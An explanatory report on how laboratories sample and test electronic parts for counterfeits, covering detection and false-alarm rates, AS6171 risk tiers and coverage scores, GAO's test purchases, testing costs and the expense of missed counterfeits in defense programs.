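Suppose 10 percent of the parts in a lot are bad, and a laboratory tests a sample of 45 with a sensitivity of 50 percent. If the misses are independent, the laboratory has about a 90 percent chance of catching at least one bad part. If the misses all have the same cause, the chance is about 50 percent, and a larger sample would hardly help. The laboratory would do better to add a test that works in another way, such as scraping the surface in addition to applying solvents.

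False alarms also matter more under zero acceptance. If a test wrongly flagged 1 percent of genuine parts, a sample of 122 from an entirely genuine lot would produce at least one false alarm 71 percent of the time. This is one reason to respond to the first suspect part by halting and, where possible, asking the maker, and to allow more testing before rejecting the lot.

### Small lots

The formulas so far assume a lot so large that drawing a part doesn't change what is left. In a small lot, each good part drawn leaves a higher share of bad ones behind, so the next draw is more likely to find one. If the lot has N parts and D of them are bad, the probability of a clean sample of n is the product of n fractions:

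**(N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)**

If a lot of 200 has two bad parts, which is again 1 percent, a sample of 122 includes at least one of them about 85 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for a very large lot. For a sample of 45, the chance is 40 percent instead of 36. For a sample of three, it is still 3 percent, because three is such a small fraction of the lot. In a lot of 1,000 with the same share of bad parts, a sample of 122 has a 73 percent chance, already close to the figure for a very large lot.

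If a lot contains exactly one bad part, the chance that the sample includes it equals the fraction of the lot that the laboratory tests. With one bad chip in a lot of 100, X-raying 45 gives a 45 percent chance of including it. Under Curtiss-Wright's plan, the inspector would look at all 100 with magnification.

Nondestructive checks of every part are practical in small lots, but destructive tests also use up the largest share of those lots. Opening three chips from a lot of ten uses up 30 percent of the purchase. If the buyer opens only one chip from lots of nine or fewer, it saves stock but relies on one die to represent up to eight others.

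### Why three opened parts can be enough

A buyer may have good reason to trust a sample of three opened packages, even though the formulas make it look almost worthless, because p is often close to zero or one. If a dealer's whole lot is the same chip from the same source, opening any one part shows which die they all contain. If every part is a clone with the wrong die, an inspector who knows what the right die looks like will see this in the first package opened. The second and third mainly guard against an error or an unusual part.

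The value of a clean sample then depends on whether the lot is uniform. Curtiss-Wright's general inspection largely checks this. The parts must have matching codes, look alike, have arrived in one shipment and have kept their physical position relative to one another. The *Checklist of Key Best Practices for Mitigating the Risk of Counterfeits*, from a US defense buying guide, advises buyers to avoid batches with different colors, dates or batch codes.

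A counterfeiter can defeat part of this check by remarking chips of many different ages with the same date code. Magnified inspection and X-ray images provide some protection because they can reveal differences that the markings may hide. If 45 X-ray images all show the same die size, frame and wire routing, at 95 percent confidence no more than about 6.4 percent of the lot differs from the rest in those features. The buyer then has evidence, beyond the printed codes, that the three opened parts represent the others.

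But the X-ray images support that conclusion only for differences that X-rays can show. Two chips may have dies of the same size and the same wiring but different circuits on the silicon. For that kind of mixture, only the three opened parts count as the sample, so the limit is again 63 percent.

Some sellers mix counterfeits with genuine parts on purpose. In I-Connect007's *X-Rayted Files*, Bill Cardoso, who runs an X-ray equipment company, writes that even supposedly reliable suppliers often do this to "pad" a shipment. He gives no data on how often, and his company profits from worry about counterfeits, so "often" is uncertain. The incentive is clear from his example of a shipment of 1,000 parts worth $90 each. A seller that replaced 50 of them with fakes would collect $4,500 for parts that cost it very little.

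Whether the plan catches this depends on which test can reveal the difference. If the 50 fakes have sanded surfaces that a careful inspector would recognize, a sample of 122 will almost certainly include at least one. If they have clean surfaces but the wrong die size, the X-ray sample will include at least one about 90 percent of the time. If they differ only in the circuitry on the die, the three opened parts will include a fake about 14 percent of the time. A seller who padded with ten fakes instead of 50 would earn $900 and reduce that 14 percent chance to 3 percent.

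A buyer who suspects mixing therefore gains little by opening one or two more packages. If 5 percent of a very large lot were counterfeit, the buyer would have to open 59 parts to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one counterfeit. Finding a nondestructive test that can detect the difference and applying it to every part would make more sense. An inspector of AI accelerators would face the same choice, with much more expensive parts.

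### Random and directed selection

Every formula above assumes that each part in the lot has the same chance of being in the sample. Taking parts from the top of the tray violates this assumption, because the seller may have packed the good ones there. Chips also often come in order on a long reel of tape, and someone may have spliced a stretch of fakes into the middle.

AS6171 requires the laboratory to record how it chose the parts. PJLA's checklist gives as examples random selection from the beginning, center or end of a reel, and selection of parts that look different from the rest. The second method, directed selection, has a better chance of finding a counterfeit but loses the statistical guarantee.

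Curtiss-Wright's rule for XRF is to test one part from each variation seen under magnification, which is directed selection. Suppose 20 parts in a lot of 1,000 have slightly duller pins. A random sample of three parts would include at least one of them about 6 percent of the time, while an inspector who has noticed the difference can include one every time.

Directed selection helps only if the inspector can see differences between counterfeit and genuine parts. If they look the same, choosing the odd-looking parts gives no advantage and may be worse than choosing at random, because it concentrates testing on parts with harmless scuffs. A clean directed sample also doesn't justify any claim about the rest of the lot. If the three strangest-looking parts all have the correct pin finish, that is reassuring, but the 63 percent limit doesn't apply because the inspector didn't choose them at random.

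It makes sense to draw a random sample large enough to support a statement about the lot, then add any parts that look suspicious. The order of work under AS6171 makes this possible. SAE's *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by External Visual Inspection* puts sample selection in the same method as the general look over the lot, before the detailed inspection begins. The inspector who draws the sample has therefore already seen all the parts. This helps in spotting anomalies, but it also lets a careless or dishonest inspector leave odd parts out of the sample. An auditor can check the laboratory's written record of how it selected the sample.

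The sample must also come from the lot the buyer will receive. Curtiss-Wright makes the purchaser responsible for ensuring this. L-3's memory chips, which the supplier sampled itself, show what can happen when the sample comes from elsewhere.

### How the risk tier sets the amount of testing

AS6171 gives each purchase a risk score that places it in one of five tiers, from very low to critical, each with a corresponding level of laboratory testing, because no single plan suits both a chip in a missile and a chip in an office printer. *A Semi-Quantitative Risk Assessment Standard for Counterfeit Electronics Detection* (Collier, Walters and colleagues, 2014) outlined the method while SAE's committee was still drafting the standard. "Semi-quantitative" means that the assessor scores a set of criteria, so the result is a ranking of concern, not a measured probability.

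According to Azarian, the three main inputs to the score are a supplier score for the risk that the part is counterfeit, a component score for the worst effect its failure could have on the product's function, and a product score for the worst consequence if the product fails. An adjustment then accounts for the part's availability and any earlier reports of problems with it. An obsolete chip with a history of problem reports, bought from an unfamiliar broker for a flight computer, should therefore get far more testing than an ordinary chip bought from a well-known distributor for workshop equipment.

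The company that will use the part has much of this information, so PJLA's checklist calls for one of its engineers to assess the tier. A distributor that sends parts to a laboratory before it has a buyer may not know whether they will end up in an aircraft or a test bench. The default moderate tier could then require too little testing for a flight-critical part and more than necessary for a trivial one.

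The standard also has a way to judge whether a set of tests is adequate for a tier. It lists 69 counterfeit defects, such as damaged pins, traces of old markings and incorrect materials. For each test plan, the laboratory calculates the counterfeit defect coverage (CDC), the average confidence of detecting each defect relevant to that type of part. Azarian gives 65 percent as the target confidence for the moderate tier. The laboratory's report must list as under-covered any defect that the plan would detect with less than the target confidence, and must also list any defect that the plan would not detect at all.

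A laboratory can reach the target with different combinations of tests, depending on its equipment and how the part is built. SAE's *Suspect/Counterfeit Test Evaluation Method* (2016) describes how to choose the test sequence with the highest coverage within given cost and time limits.

The chance of catching a bad lot depends on the share of bad parts and the number sampled as well as on coverage, which is an average over types of defect. A 65 percent coverage target therefore does not mean a 65 percent chance of detection. A laboratory could add tests until its coverage was excellent and still open only three packages. If 1 percent of the parts in a lot had the wrong die and nothing else distinguished them, the laboratory would miss the problem about 97 times in 100.

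## How often do the tests catch a counterfeit, and how often do they suspect a genuine part?

The sampling formulas require a value for sensitivity, and a buyer also needs to know how often a laboratory will suspect a genuine part. There is little public evidence on either. The most detailed test-by-test results come from GAO, whose investigators bought parts on internet trading platforms in 2011 and early 2012 and paid a laboratory to examine them.

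### Sixteen purchases over the internet

The investigators invented a company, including its owner, employees, website and business references. They applied to join three platforms where brokers sell hard-to-find military parts. Two accepted the company, and none of the three contacted the references.

The investigators then requested quotes for three groups of parts: rare or obsolete chips with real part numbers, parts with real numbers but date codes later than the maker's last production, and parts with numbers that had never existed. They specified new parts in original packaging, with no mixed date codes. Replies came from 396 vendors, 334 of them in China. For each order, they chose the first of the cheapest vendors to supply enough information to complete the purchase. All 13 vendors they bought from were in China.

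Vendors filled all four orders for nonexistent part numbers, and checking with the makers was enough to expose those. The other 12 purchases went for testing to SMT Corporation, Sharpe's company, which judged them all to be suspect counterfeits. Each purchase contained several parts, but the laboratory recorded one result per test for each purchase. The table counts the purchases that failed each test.

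| Test | Rare or obsolete parts | Impossible date codes | All purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | 7 of 7 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 12 |
| Electron microscopy | 5 of 7 | 5 of 5 | 10 of 12 |
| Opening the package | 6 of 7 | 3 of 5 | 9 of 12 |
| XRF | 4 of 7 | 2 of 5 | 6 of 12 |
| X-ray imaging | 2 of 7 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 12 |
| Dimensions | 1 of 7 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 12 |
| Solderability | 0 of 7 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 12 |
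| Ordinary solvents and scraping | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 6 |
| Heated solvent | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 4 |

The last two rows have smaller totals because the laboratory skipped tests that didn't suit a part's construction. It ran no electrical tests, so the purchases provide no evidence about the DC measurements that AS6171 now requires by default.

Every purchase failed at least three tests, so the tests overlapped a good deal. Three purchases of the same memory chip passed when the laboratory opened the packages, but all three had failed visual inspection and electron microscopy. These purchases resemble the hypothetical chip with the right die and a false surface.

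The results also bear on whether a few opened packages can represent a lot. In at least eight of the 12 purchases, the dies differed from one another in size, markings or revision, even though the investigators had asked for uniform lots. X-ray imaging revealed the difference in only three of those eight. In the other five, the laboratory had to open packages to see it, so a buyer who relied on matching X-ray images would have wrongly concluded that those lots were uniform.

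### Why these are not detection rates

All 12 purchases failed visual inspection, but 12 is too few to show that the test catches every counterfeit. Even if the purchases had been a random sample of all counterfeits, a test that misses 22 percent of counterfeits would still have about a 5 percent chance of catching all 12.

The parts GAO bought were not a random sample, and GAO warned that its results can't be used to infer how common counterfeits are. The investigators' buying methods probably also made the counterfeits easier to detect. They bought from the cheapest vendors. In five orders, they asked for a date code that no genuine chip could have, so somebody had to alter the markings to fill the order. Visual inspection and electron microscopy are best at finding altered markings.

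Some of the counterfeiting was also crude. On one purchase, the heated solvent uncovered a different maker's name and a different part number. Two packages from another purchase contained dies from a competitor of the claimed maker, one with a 1986 copyright date and the other with a 1992 date. Better counterfeits would presumably have failed less often.

The XRF row shows how much a rate can depend on the choice of parts. XRF failed six of the 12 purchases, a sensitivity of 50 percent. Those six were all the purchases of two part types, an amplifier and a voltage regulator, whose pins should have contained at least 3 percent lead and contained none. XRF failed no purchase of the other two types. If the Senate committee had given the investigators a different list of part numbers, the rate could have been anywhere from zero to 100 percent.

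The laboratory also didn't judge each test separately. When it opened one of the rare parts, a chip that switches between signals, it found dies with too few markings to identify. It counted this as a failure because the heated solvent had already revealed another maker's part number, so the dies couldn't be the right ones. Without the solvent result, the package-opening test would have failed five of the seven rare parts instead of six.

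The table's counts are also partly circular, because the laboratory used the same tests to decide which parts were counterfeit. It would have classed a counterfeit that passed them all as genuine. The makers' records provide an independent check in at least seven of the 12 cases, where the marked date fell after production or sales had ended. One memory chip, for example, carried a 2007 date code, but its maker had last shipped that part in 2003.

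Finally, the set contained no parts known to be genuine. A laboratory that called everything counterfeit would have received the same perfect score, so the purchases don't show how often the tests flag genuine parts as counterfeit.

### Why 65 percent coverage is not a 65 percent chance of detection

Counterfeit defect coverage, the AS6171 score for a test plan, is an average over a list of defects, so it doesn't provide the missing detection rates either.

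An invented plan that meets the 65 percent target for moderate risk, with only five defects on the list, shows the difference:

| Defect | Confidence that the plan detects it |
|---|---|
| Traces of an earlier part number | 95% |
| Reworked pins | 90% |
| Wrong metal in the pin finish | 80% |
| Electrical measurement outside the limits | 50% |
| Altered wiring on the die | 10% |
| **Average (coverage)** | **65%** |

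Suppose a dealer re-marks a used chip and leaves the first three defects. The plan misses the chip only if it misses all three. If the misses are independent, the chance of that is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.1 percent, so the laboratory catches the chip 99.9 percent of the time. The laboratory catches a factory reject whose only defect is a bad electrical measurement half the time, and a chip whose only defect is altered wiring one time in ten. It can't catch an overproduced chip that is identical to the authorized product, because that chip has none of the defects.

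Coverage is therefore an average over a list of defects, while the chance of detecting a particular counterfeit depends on which defects it has. A laboratory could stop looking for altered wiring, improve its electrical testing from 50 to 60 percent, and keep the same 65 percent score. So the laboratory's list of under-covered defects is more useful to a buyer than the average. In the example, the list would show that the plan is weak on electrical faults and nearly useless on altered wiring.

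Azarian said in 2022 that the standard's committee was removing a second score, which measured coverage by type of counterfeit. Without that score, a buyer worried mainly about one type, such as clones, would depend even more on the list of under-covered defects.

Coverage also doesn't measure false alarms, so a plan that flagged every part, genuine or not, would have a perfect score.

The score also depends on the accuracy of the confidence figures that go into it. Six years after the standard came out, Azarian, the chair of the committee, still listed a need for unbiased data on how well the tests work against counterfeits of different types and quality. The confidence figures therefore probably rest largely on expert judgment.

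### What happens when laboratories judge the same parts

One way to get better data is a round robin, in which an organizer gives parts of known origin to several laboratories and compares their verdicts. *On The Limits of Test in Assuring the Integrity of Products* (Cohen and Lee, 2014), written at the Institute for Defense Analyses for the Pentagon's microelectronics office, describes a trial in which 11 laboratories each received one counterfeit part and one authentic part. One laboratory called the counterfeit authentic, two called the authentic part counterfeit, and another could not reach a conclusion.

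Cohen and Lee put the miss rate at 18 percent and the false-alarm rate at 28 percent. Those figures fit the results only if the undecided laboratory counts as wrong on both parts, which seems harsh, since a laboratory that admits uncertainty does less damage than one that gives the wrong answer. Among the ten laboratories that decided, one missed the counterfeit and two flagged the genuine part as counterfeit, for rates of 10 and 20 percent. With so few laboratories, either true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. The results also depend on the two kinds of part the organizer chose.

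Still, this trial measured what the internet purchases could not, because it included genuine parts and the organizer knew which ones they were. It also evaluated the laboratory's final verdict, which combines the results of all its tests with the judgment of its staff.

Misses at this level probably share a cause, such as the coating that resists solvents, so testing more parts from the same uniform lot helps little. If sensitivity is 82 percent, the chance of catching a counterfeit will not rise much above 82 percent.

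Later trials suggest that these error rates were not unusual. Foster (2022), who managed work on obsolete parts at the Defense Logistics Agency, summarized several round-robin trials in the abstract of a conference talk. Rates of false alarms or misses reached 64 percent, and typical rates exceeded 10 percent. The abstract doesn't describe the trials' designs or give counts, so it is unclear whether the 64 percent came from a very difficult part or from poor laboratories.

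Foster found that laboratories differed widely in their ability to detect counterfeits, and that those with more staff turnover were less accurate. This fits with how much the work depends on visual judgment. An inspector who has seen hundreds of resurfaced packages can recognize sanding under a coating that a new employee with the same microscope may miss. Two laboratories with the same equipment and the same coverage score could therefore have very different error rates. Foster also notes that actual effectiveness can fall well short of the AS6171 projection if a laboratory performs or interprets the tests badly.

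Practice with feedback seems to help. In the round robins that Foster describes, laboratories received individual comments on their results and improved from year to year. GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016) reports that a defense contractor developed similar round robins because industry and government doubted the quality of testing. The contractor sent defective parts to its own laboratories and the outside ones it hired, then gave each participant everyone's results with the names removed. University and government laboratories joined later. NASA officials said their laboratories took part to build up in-house testing because they lacked confidence in outside laboratories.

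None of these accounts describes the trials as blind, and laboratories that know they are in a trial may take more care than they do with a routine order. A blind trial would send known counterfeits and genuine parts through ordinary purchase orders. SAE's *Industry Standards to Mitigate Counterfeit Risk in Supply Chain*, a chart of how the standards fit together, includes a provider of proficiency tests that would certify operators for particular AS6171 methods. The round robins test whole laboratories and don't produce error rates for each method, but a permanent scheme of this kind could.

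### Counterfeits that get through

A laboratory rarely learns which counterfeits it missed. If a counterfeit passes, the buyer installs it, and nobody has a reason to examine the part again unless it fails. Records of missed counterfeits are therefore biased toward those that don't work properly.

Goetz and Varma (2017), in *Counterfeit Electronic Components Identification*, describe a counterfeit that initially went undetected at their employer, the defense contractor Northrop Grumman. Two control boards for an antenna failed a functional test because they could not write to certain memory addresses at full speed. The engineers traced the fault to a memory chip, which the company had bought from a broker on its approved list because the maker's authorized distributor had none.

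The engineers compared 15 other suspect chips with one authentic chip. They found anomalies, but not enough to reject the chips as counterfeit. The program required parts stored for more than three years to have their pins coated with fresh solder before use, which could have caused the anomalies. The engineers found subtle differences between the suspect chips and the authentic one only after further analysis. But they couldn't tell from one authentic chip how much genuine chips vary.

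The chips reached finished boards despite any checks on arrival. AS6171's default electrical tests might not have caught them either, because those are DC tests and the fault appeared when the chip had to write data at speed.

Goetz and Varma also cite a 2001 article about a US distributor that paid a Chinese broker $70,000 for ceramic capacitors during a shortage. The capacitors passed two quality inspections before someone discovered the problem on the equipment maker's production floor.

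Some counterfeiters design their methods to evade inspection. Besides the acetone-proof coating and the marking removal that needs no new coating, Sharpe told the Senate about a third process, which his company reported in November 2011, for removing and reconditioning the top surface of ceramic packages. He believed that counterfeiters were "most certainly monitoring our level of detection expertise", and that most open-market suppliers already couldn't detect many of the techniques in-house. His company sold more advanced testing, so he had an interest in saying so. But it is plausible that, as he describes, once a test becomes common, counterfeiters learn what it looks for and find a process that doesn't leave that trace.

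A sensitivity measured in one year can therefore overstate the share of counterfeits that the same tests catch a few years later. It also covers only kinds of counterfeit that someone has already detected, because a trial can't include the others. In 2016, officials at the Navy's testing center in Crane, Indiana, told GAO that clones reverse-engineered from stolen designs were an emerging threat. These would lack the sanding marks and reworked pins that exposed the parts bought on the internet.

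Cohen and Lee concluded that testing works best on simple, low-quality parts and poorly on complex, high-quality ones. An AI accelerator is an extreme example of a complex, high-quality part.

### Genuine parts that look wrong

Genuine parts can have scratches, poor solder or faulty measurements. Goetz and Varma advise that an anomaly should lead the receiving inspector to decide whether the shipment needs more examination, not to conclude that it is counterfeit.

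Even the maker may not give a definite answer. In two purchases of a voltage regulator, the laboratory found different die revisions in what was supposed to be a single lot. The maker called that "very unusual" and suspicious, but did not say it was impossible. A date code from years after production ended is much stronger evidence.

Cohen and Lee give several reasons for false alarms. Measurements vary, and the laboratory may know too little about its reference part. The buyer also lacks the maker's test programs and can hardly tell which differences should cause concern.

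The effect of false alarms depends on how common counterfeits are. Let c be the share of lots that are counterfeit, s the chance that the laboratory flags a counterfeit lot, and f the chance that it flags a genuine one. Of all the lots it flags, the share that really are counterfeit is:

**sc / [sc + f(1 − c)]**

Cohen and Lee estimate c, the counterfeit rate, for two kinds of source. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys mostly obsolete parts, found that at least 1.3 percent of its purchases were counterfeit, and by some measures up to 8.6 percent. Cohen and Lee think the rate is probably much lower than 0.01 percent for parts from the original manufacturer or its authorized distributors. The table applies the rates from their round robin, 82 percent for s and 28 percent for f, to 10,000 lots.

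| Share of lots that are counterfeit | Counterfeit lots flagged | Genuine lots flagged | Chance that a flagged lot is counterfeit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6% | 705 | 2,559 | 22% |
| 1.3% | 107 | 2,764 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 2,800 | 0.03% |

The round robin was small, and its false-alarm rate may be too high. At the better end of the error rates Foster reports as typical, a laboratory would miss 10 percent of counterfeit lots and flag 10 percent of genuine ones. Even then, a flagged lot would have only about an 11 percent chance of being counterfeit at the 1.3 percent counterfeit rate.

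These figures are averages over strong and weak evidence. The chance is far higher than 4 percent if an old part number appears under a coating, and may be lower if the laboratory has found only a slightly odd surface texture.

This makes it harder to apply the AS6171 rule that a part is suspect when it is more likely than not to be counterfeit. The laboratory that takes the order collects all the test results, including those from subcontracted tests, and Azarian says it must base a single final conclusion on them. At a counterfeit rate of 1.3 percent and a sensitivity of 82 percent, a flag would meet that standard on average only if the false-alarm rate were below about 1.1 percent. A laboratory that ignores how rare counterfeits are could apply the rule in good faith and still be wrong about most of the lots it flags.

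A second laboratory helps only modestly. If the buyer rejects a lot only when both laboratories flag it, and their errors are independent, the chance that a rejected lot is counterfeit rises from 4 to 10 percent at the 1.3 percent counterfeit rate. But the buyer then accepts a third of the counterfeit lots. Confirmation from the maker, where available, helps much more.

If most of the AI accelerators being inspected came directly from their maker, the last row of the table would probably apply. Nearly every alarm from a test with error rates like these would be false, and a false accusation of tampering could seriously harm the chips' owner. Before accusing anyone, the inspector would need either a test with a tiny false-alarm rate or a reliable second check, such as the maker's records.

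False alarms also harm defense buyers, because these buyers often have nowhere else to get the part. Foster says a false alarm can delay the search for a source of an obsolete part by months or years.

### How much evidence is enough to report a part

GAO found in 2016 that the Pentagon had no standard process for deciding how much evidence an agency or contractor needed before filing a suspect counterfeit report in GIDEP, the shared database. Whether a suspicion became a public warning therefore depended on which agency or contractor had it. Reports were due within 60 days of discovery.

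One defense contractor said it filed a report as soon as it had any indication that a part might be counterfeit. Another first ran routine laboratory tests, which it could usually finish within the 60 days. The Navy's center in Crane used a scoring system. Its engineers weighted each kind of test or other information by its reliability, added up the points, and reported the part if the total passed a threshold. This generally took a week to a month.

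The Defense Logistics Agency, by contrast, first reported a doubtful part only as "nonconforming", meaning it didn't meet the contract's requirements, and restricted the report to government users. The agency then referred the matter for criminal investigation, which could take five to seven years. It might label the part counterfeit in the database only if investigators confirmed that it was. This practice conflicted with the agency's own policy of reporting all suspect parts. One official who had been through the training said he disagreed with the policy because he thought the database should contain only confirmed counterfeits.

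The agency supplies about 90 percent of the military's repair parts, but it filed only nine suspect counterfeit reports in fiscal years 2011 through 2015. Another system, run by the Navy for quality problems, held 268 reports that defense agencies labeled as suspect counterfeits between October 2010 and August 2015. GAO could clearly match only ten of them to a GIDEP report. Some of the rest were early suspicions that quickly proved wrong, but defense officials said at least some should have been in GIDEP.

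Part of this reluctance to report came from some contractors' worry that a supplier would sue them if a part they had reported turned out to be genuine. The 2012 defense authorization act protects contractors from civil liability for reporting if they made a reasonable effort to determine whether the part was counterfeit, but contractors disagreed about whether that was enough. ERAI received more than 4,000 reports of suspect electronic parts between 2011 and 2015, while GIDEP received 526 reports on all kinds of parts in fiscal years 2011 through 2015. Officials attributed much of the gap to ERAI's anonymous reporting. GAO did not check the reliability of ERAI's data, and a low threshold for reporting presumably lets in more mistakes. ERAI has warned, in slides on "rushing to judgment", that some organizations lack the staff and expertise to judge parts correctly.

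These differences make it impossible to infer the number of counterfeits, or how well the tests work, from the number of reports. An agency may report few counterfeits because it buys carefully, because its tests miss them, or because it waits years before calling a part counterfeit.

GAO recommended a standard process, such as tiers showing how far each part's assessment had progressed. Buyers could then see a warning early without treating it as a final finding. The Pentagon agreed and planned to specify the level of evidence in a new instruction in fiscal year 2017.

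## What does the testing cost?

Testing takes hours of work and delays use of the rest of the lot. The buyer also pays the laboratory's fee and loses the parts that the tests destroy. The fee usually matters most for cheap parts, but the destroyed samples can cost more than the fee when the parts are expensive.

### Fees and hours

AERI's *How much are manufacturers willing to pay for counterfeit detection?* (2013), a blog post by a parts distributor, priced the first stage of in-depth AS6081 testing at more than $400 per lot. That covered opening packages, X-ray imaging and XRF, while solvent tests and close external inspection were usually free. The figure comes from a seller and is thirteen years old. It also predates AS6171, which has a longer default test sequence, so testing the same lot would probably cost more today.

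Because the fee is charged per lot, testing costs more per part in small lots. A $400 fee adds 40 cents to the price of each part in a lot of 1,000, but $16 in a lot of 25. AERI describes buying the last 100 units of a part for $200 in total. They came from four lots, so testing them would have cost $1,600, eight times the price of the parts.

Mark Tehranipoor's lecture slides *Counterfeit Detection and Avoidance* (University of Florida, 2018) list a test time of several hours per part among the drawbacks of the standards. This estimate can't apply to every part in the sample, and makes more sense for the few that go through every test. In the plan he describes, an inspector examines 119 parts in detail, and three of them go on to the solvents, XRF and decapsulation. At three hours each, 119 parts would take about 357 hours, or nearly nine working weeks, and no laboratory could do that for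 $400.

Electrical testing also requires someone to program the test machine for each type of chip. Tehranipoor notes that this requires a description of the circuit, which the buyer of an obsolete part may not have. The programming takes as long for 20 chips as for 2,000. Imaging the circuitry on the die is even slower. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes such methods as slow, resource-intensive and often destructive, especially those that use ion beams and electron microscopes.

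### Destroyed parts and delay

Curtiss-Wright's plan opens three parts from each date code. If AERI's four lots had four different date codes and at least ten parts each, the plan would have destroyed 12 of the 100 parts. At $2 each, those 12 were worth $24, far less than the $1,600 fee. But if these really were the last 100 in existence, the owner would have lost 12 percent of an irreplaceable stock.

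Destroying a part that is still in production costs only its purchase price. If three parts are opened for a $400 fee, the destroyed parts cost more than the fee when each is worth more than about $133. An AI accelerator costs far more than that. The cost of the destroyed parts is one reason buyers keep destructive samples small.

The only figures for delay come from laboratories' advertising. Micross' *Counterfeit Mitigation*, an undated web page, offers AS6081 tests in as little as three days and full-lot AS6171 testing in as little as two weeks. Its flyer, *Counterfeit Mitigation Services*, gives standard lead times of less than ten days. These are a seller's best cases. Some tests also have a minimum duration. In Tehranipoor's outline, the critical tier includes burn-in, which takes 240 hours for space-grade parts, so testing them takes at least ten days even if the laboratory does everything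 else at the same time.

A ten-day wait matters more when the part is holding up other work. Micross's sales pitch is that having 99.9 percent of an assembly's components isn't enough, because production can't start without the last one. A two-week wait costs little for a buyer restocking a warehouse but a lot for one with a grounded aircraft.

### Choosing tests within a budget

*An Overview of Risk-Based EEE Counterfeit Part Detection Based on SAE AS6171* (2018) is a conference paper on how the standard sets the level of testing. It includes a case study in which several test plans address the same risk, so the laboratory can choose among them based on cost, time or available equipment.

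AS6171/1 is SAE's procedure for finding the test plan with the highest coverage within limits on money and time. If that coverage is too low, the laboratory relaxes the limits and tries again.

An invented example with three defects and four tests shows how this works. It assumes that a plan's confidence of detecting each defect equals the confidence of its best test for that defect.

| Test | Fee | Traces of old markings | Wrong die | Electrical fault |
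|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvents and scraping | $50 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| X-ray imaging | $100 | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Opening the package | $200 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| DC electrical tests | $250 | 0% | 45% | 60% |

With a budget of $300, the best plan is solvents and scraping plus the DC tests. Its coverage is the average of 90, 45 and 60 percent, or 65 percent, which meets the target for moderate risk. Solvents and scraping plus opening the package would cost $250 but reach only 60 percent. A budget of $500 would pay for all three and raise coverage to 80 percent.

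With four tests there are only 16 possible combinations, but with 20 there are more than a million. Auburn University's *CVAT*, a web tool developed with US Army funding to supplement AS6171, searches them with a method called branch and bound, which discards whole groups of plans that can't beat the best one found so far. In the example, no plan without solvents and scraping can exceed 50 percent coverage, so once the program has found the 65 percent plan, it can skip all of those. The tool uses expert ratings of how well each test detects each defect, along with round-robin results from several established laboratories.

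The highest-scoring plan in the example has only a 45 percent chance of detecting a wrong die, although the budget allowed for a test that would detect it 90 percent of the time. A buyer worried about clones should prefer the lower-scoring plan that includes that test. The budget should also include the value of the parts destroyed, since otherwise the program will treat opening a $10,000 chip as no more expensive than opening a $2 one.

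SAE does not allow this method of selection at the critical tier. A likely reason is that a critical part gets nearly every test anyway. Tehranipoor's outline of the tiers leaves out only a simple electrical check, which is used at the lowest tier and replaced by fuller measurements. A spending cap would also be hard to justify for parts whose failure could bring down an aircraft. Tehranipoor's outline may follow a draft, because it asks for more electrical testing at moderate risk than the published default.

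### What a missed counterfeit costs

Lieutenant General Patrick O'Reilly (2011), then director of the Missile Defense Agency, told the Senate committee about seven incidents involving roughly 1,300 counterfeit parts. They had cost his agency about $4 million. The cases show how much depends on when someone notices the problem:

| Part | How it came to light | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency synthesizer | Search of the stockroom | 67 parts caught before installation |
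| Operational amplifier | Two failures in acceptance testing | 20 assemblies and 150 parts affected |
| Voltage regulator | Wrong behavior in acceptance testing | 38 assemblies reworked, 250 parts discarded |
| Read-only memory | One failure in acceptance testing | Almost 800 parts removed from finished hardware |

The largest case, in the mission computers of the THAAD interceptor, accounted for $3 million of the $4 million. Senator Levin put it at nearly $2.7 million in the hearing record, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts* (2012). A news summary of the committee's final report, Homeland Security Consultancy's *DOD Pledges Action Against Suspect Electronics* (2012), gives $2.6 million as of October 2011. Rounding and timing probably explain the differences. The suspect chips were already in 50 computers, so the repair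 cost $52,000 to $60,000 per computer.

The THAAD chips were memory devices, so they are probably the chips in the last row of the table. If so, each cost about $3,750 to remove and replace. The warning signs in that row included several date codes in the purchase and evidence of earlier use, which an inspector can often find with a magnifier before anyone solders the parts to a board.

O'Reilly expected costs to rise steeply after deployment. He said that recovering parts from possibly hundreds of fielded systems could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that he did not want a $2 part to destroy the reliability of a $12 million interceptor. He was warning about a possible problem, and his agency had no indication of counterfeits in fielded mission-critical hardware.

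Skipping inspection saved money on a part for the Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft. BAE Systems hired Tandex Test Labs to find about 300 chips for an ice-detection module and screen them for counterfeiting. Tandex screened the first 50 and sent the other 250 or so without inspecting them, according to TMCnet's *Senate Armed Services Committee Hearing on Counterfeit Electronic Parts* (2011), a reprint of the committee's background note. One chip later fell out of its socket and turned up loose inside a module on Boeing's flight line. BAE then found bent pins, inconsistent markings and parts of different sizes in the lot. An inspector could have found all of these in perhaps a few hours, without an X-ray machine or acid.

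Some contractors argued that a counterfeit should work as well as a new part if it passes the tests of the finished system. Xilinx, whose chips the P-8A parts imitated, told the committee that such devices might work at first, but that it "may be next to impossible to predict what amount of life is remaining". If testing misses a counterfeit, the buyer may therefore have to replace parts that still work.

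### Who should pay

Taxpayers paid for the THAAD repair. The Senate Armed Services Committee concluded that letting contractors recover such costs gave them little reason to look for counterfeits. It noted that Raytheon and BAE already charged their own suppliers for replacing bad parts. The resulting law, U.S. Congress' *NDAA FY2012 Sec 818* (2011), called for rules making contractors responsible for detecting counterfeits and for any rework.

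This means the cost of a missed counterfeit now comes out of the contractor's own profits. Contractors objected when the Pentagon implemented the law. Law360's *DOD Counterfeit Parts Rule Signals Tough Enforcement* (2014) reported their fear that expensive testing and vetting would drive some companies out of defense work. In a later rule on sources of parts, the Department of Defense (2016) answered that a prudent contractor should inspect and test untraceable parts "notwithstanding this rule". That is a fair reply to a company that would rather not test at all, but it doesn't establish how much testing a cheap part needs.

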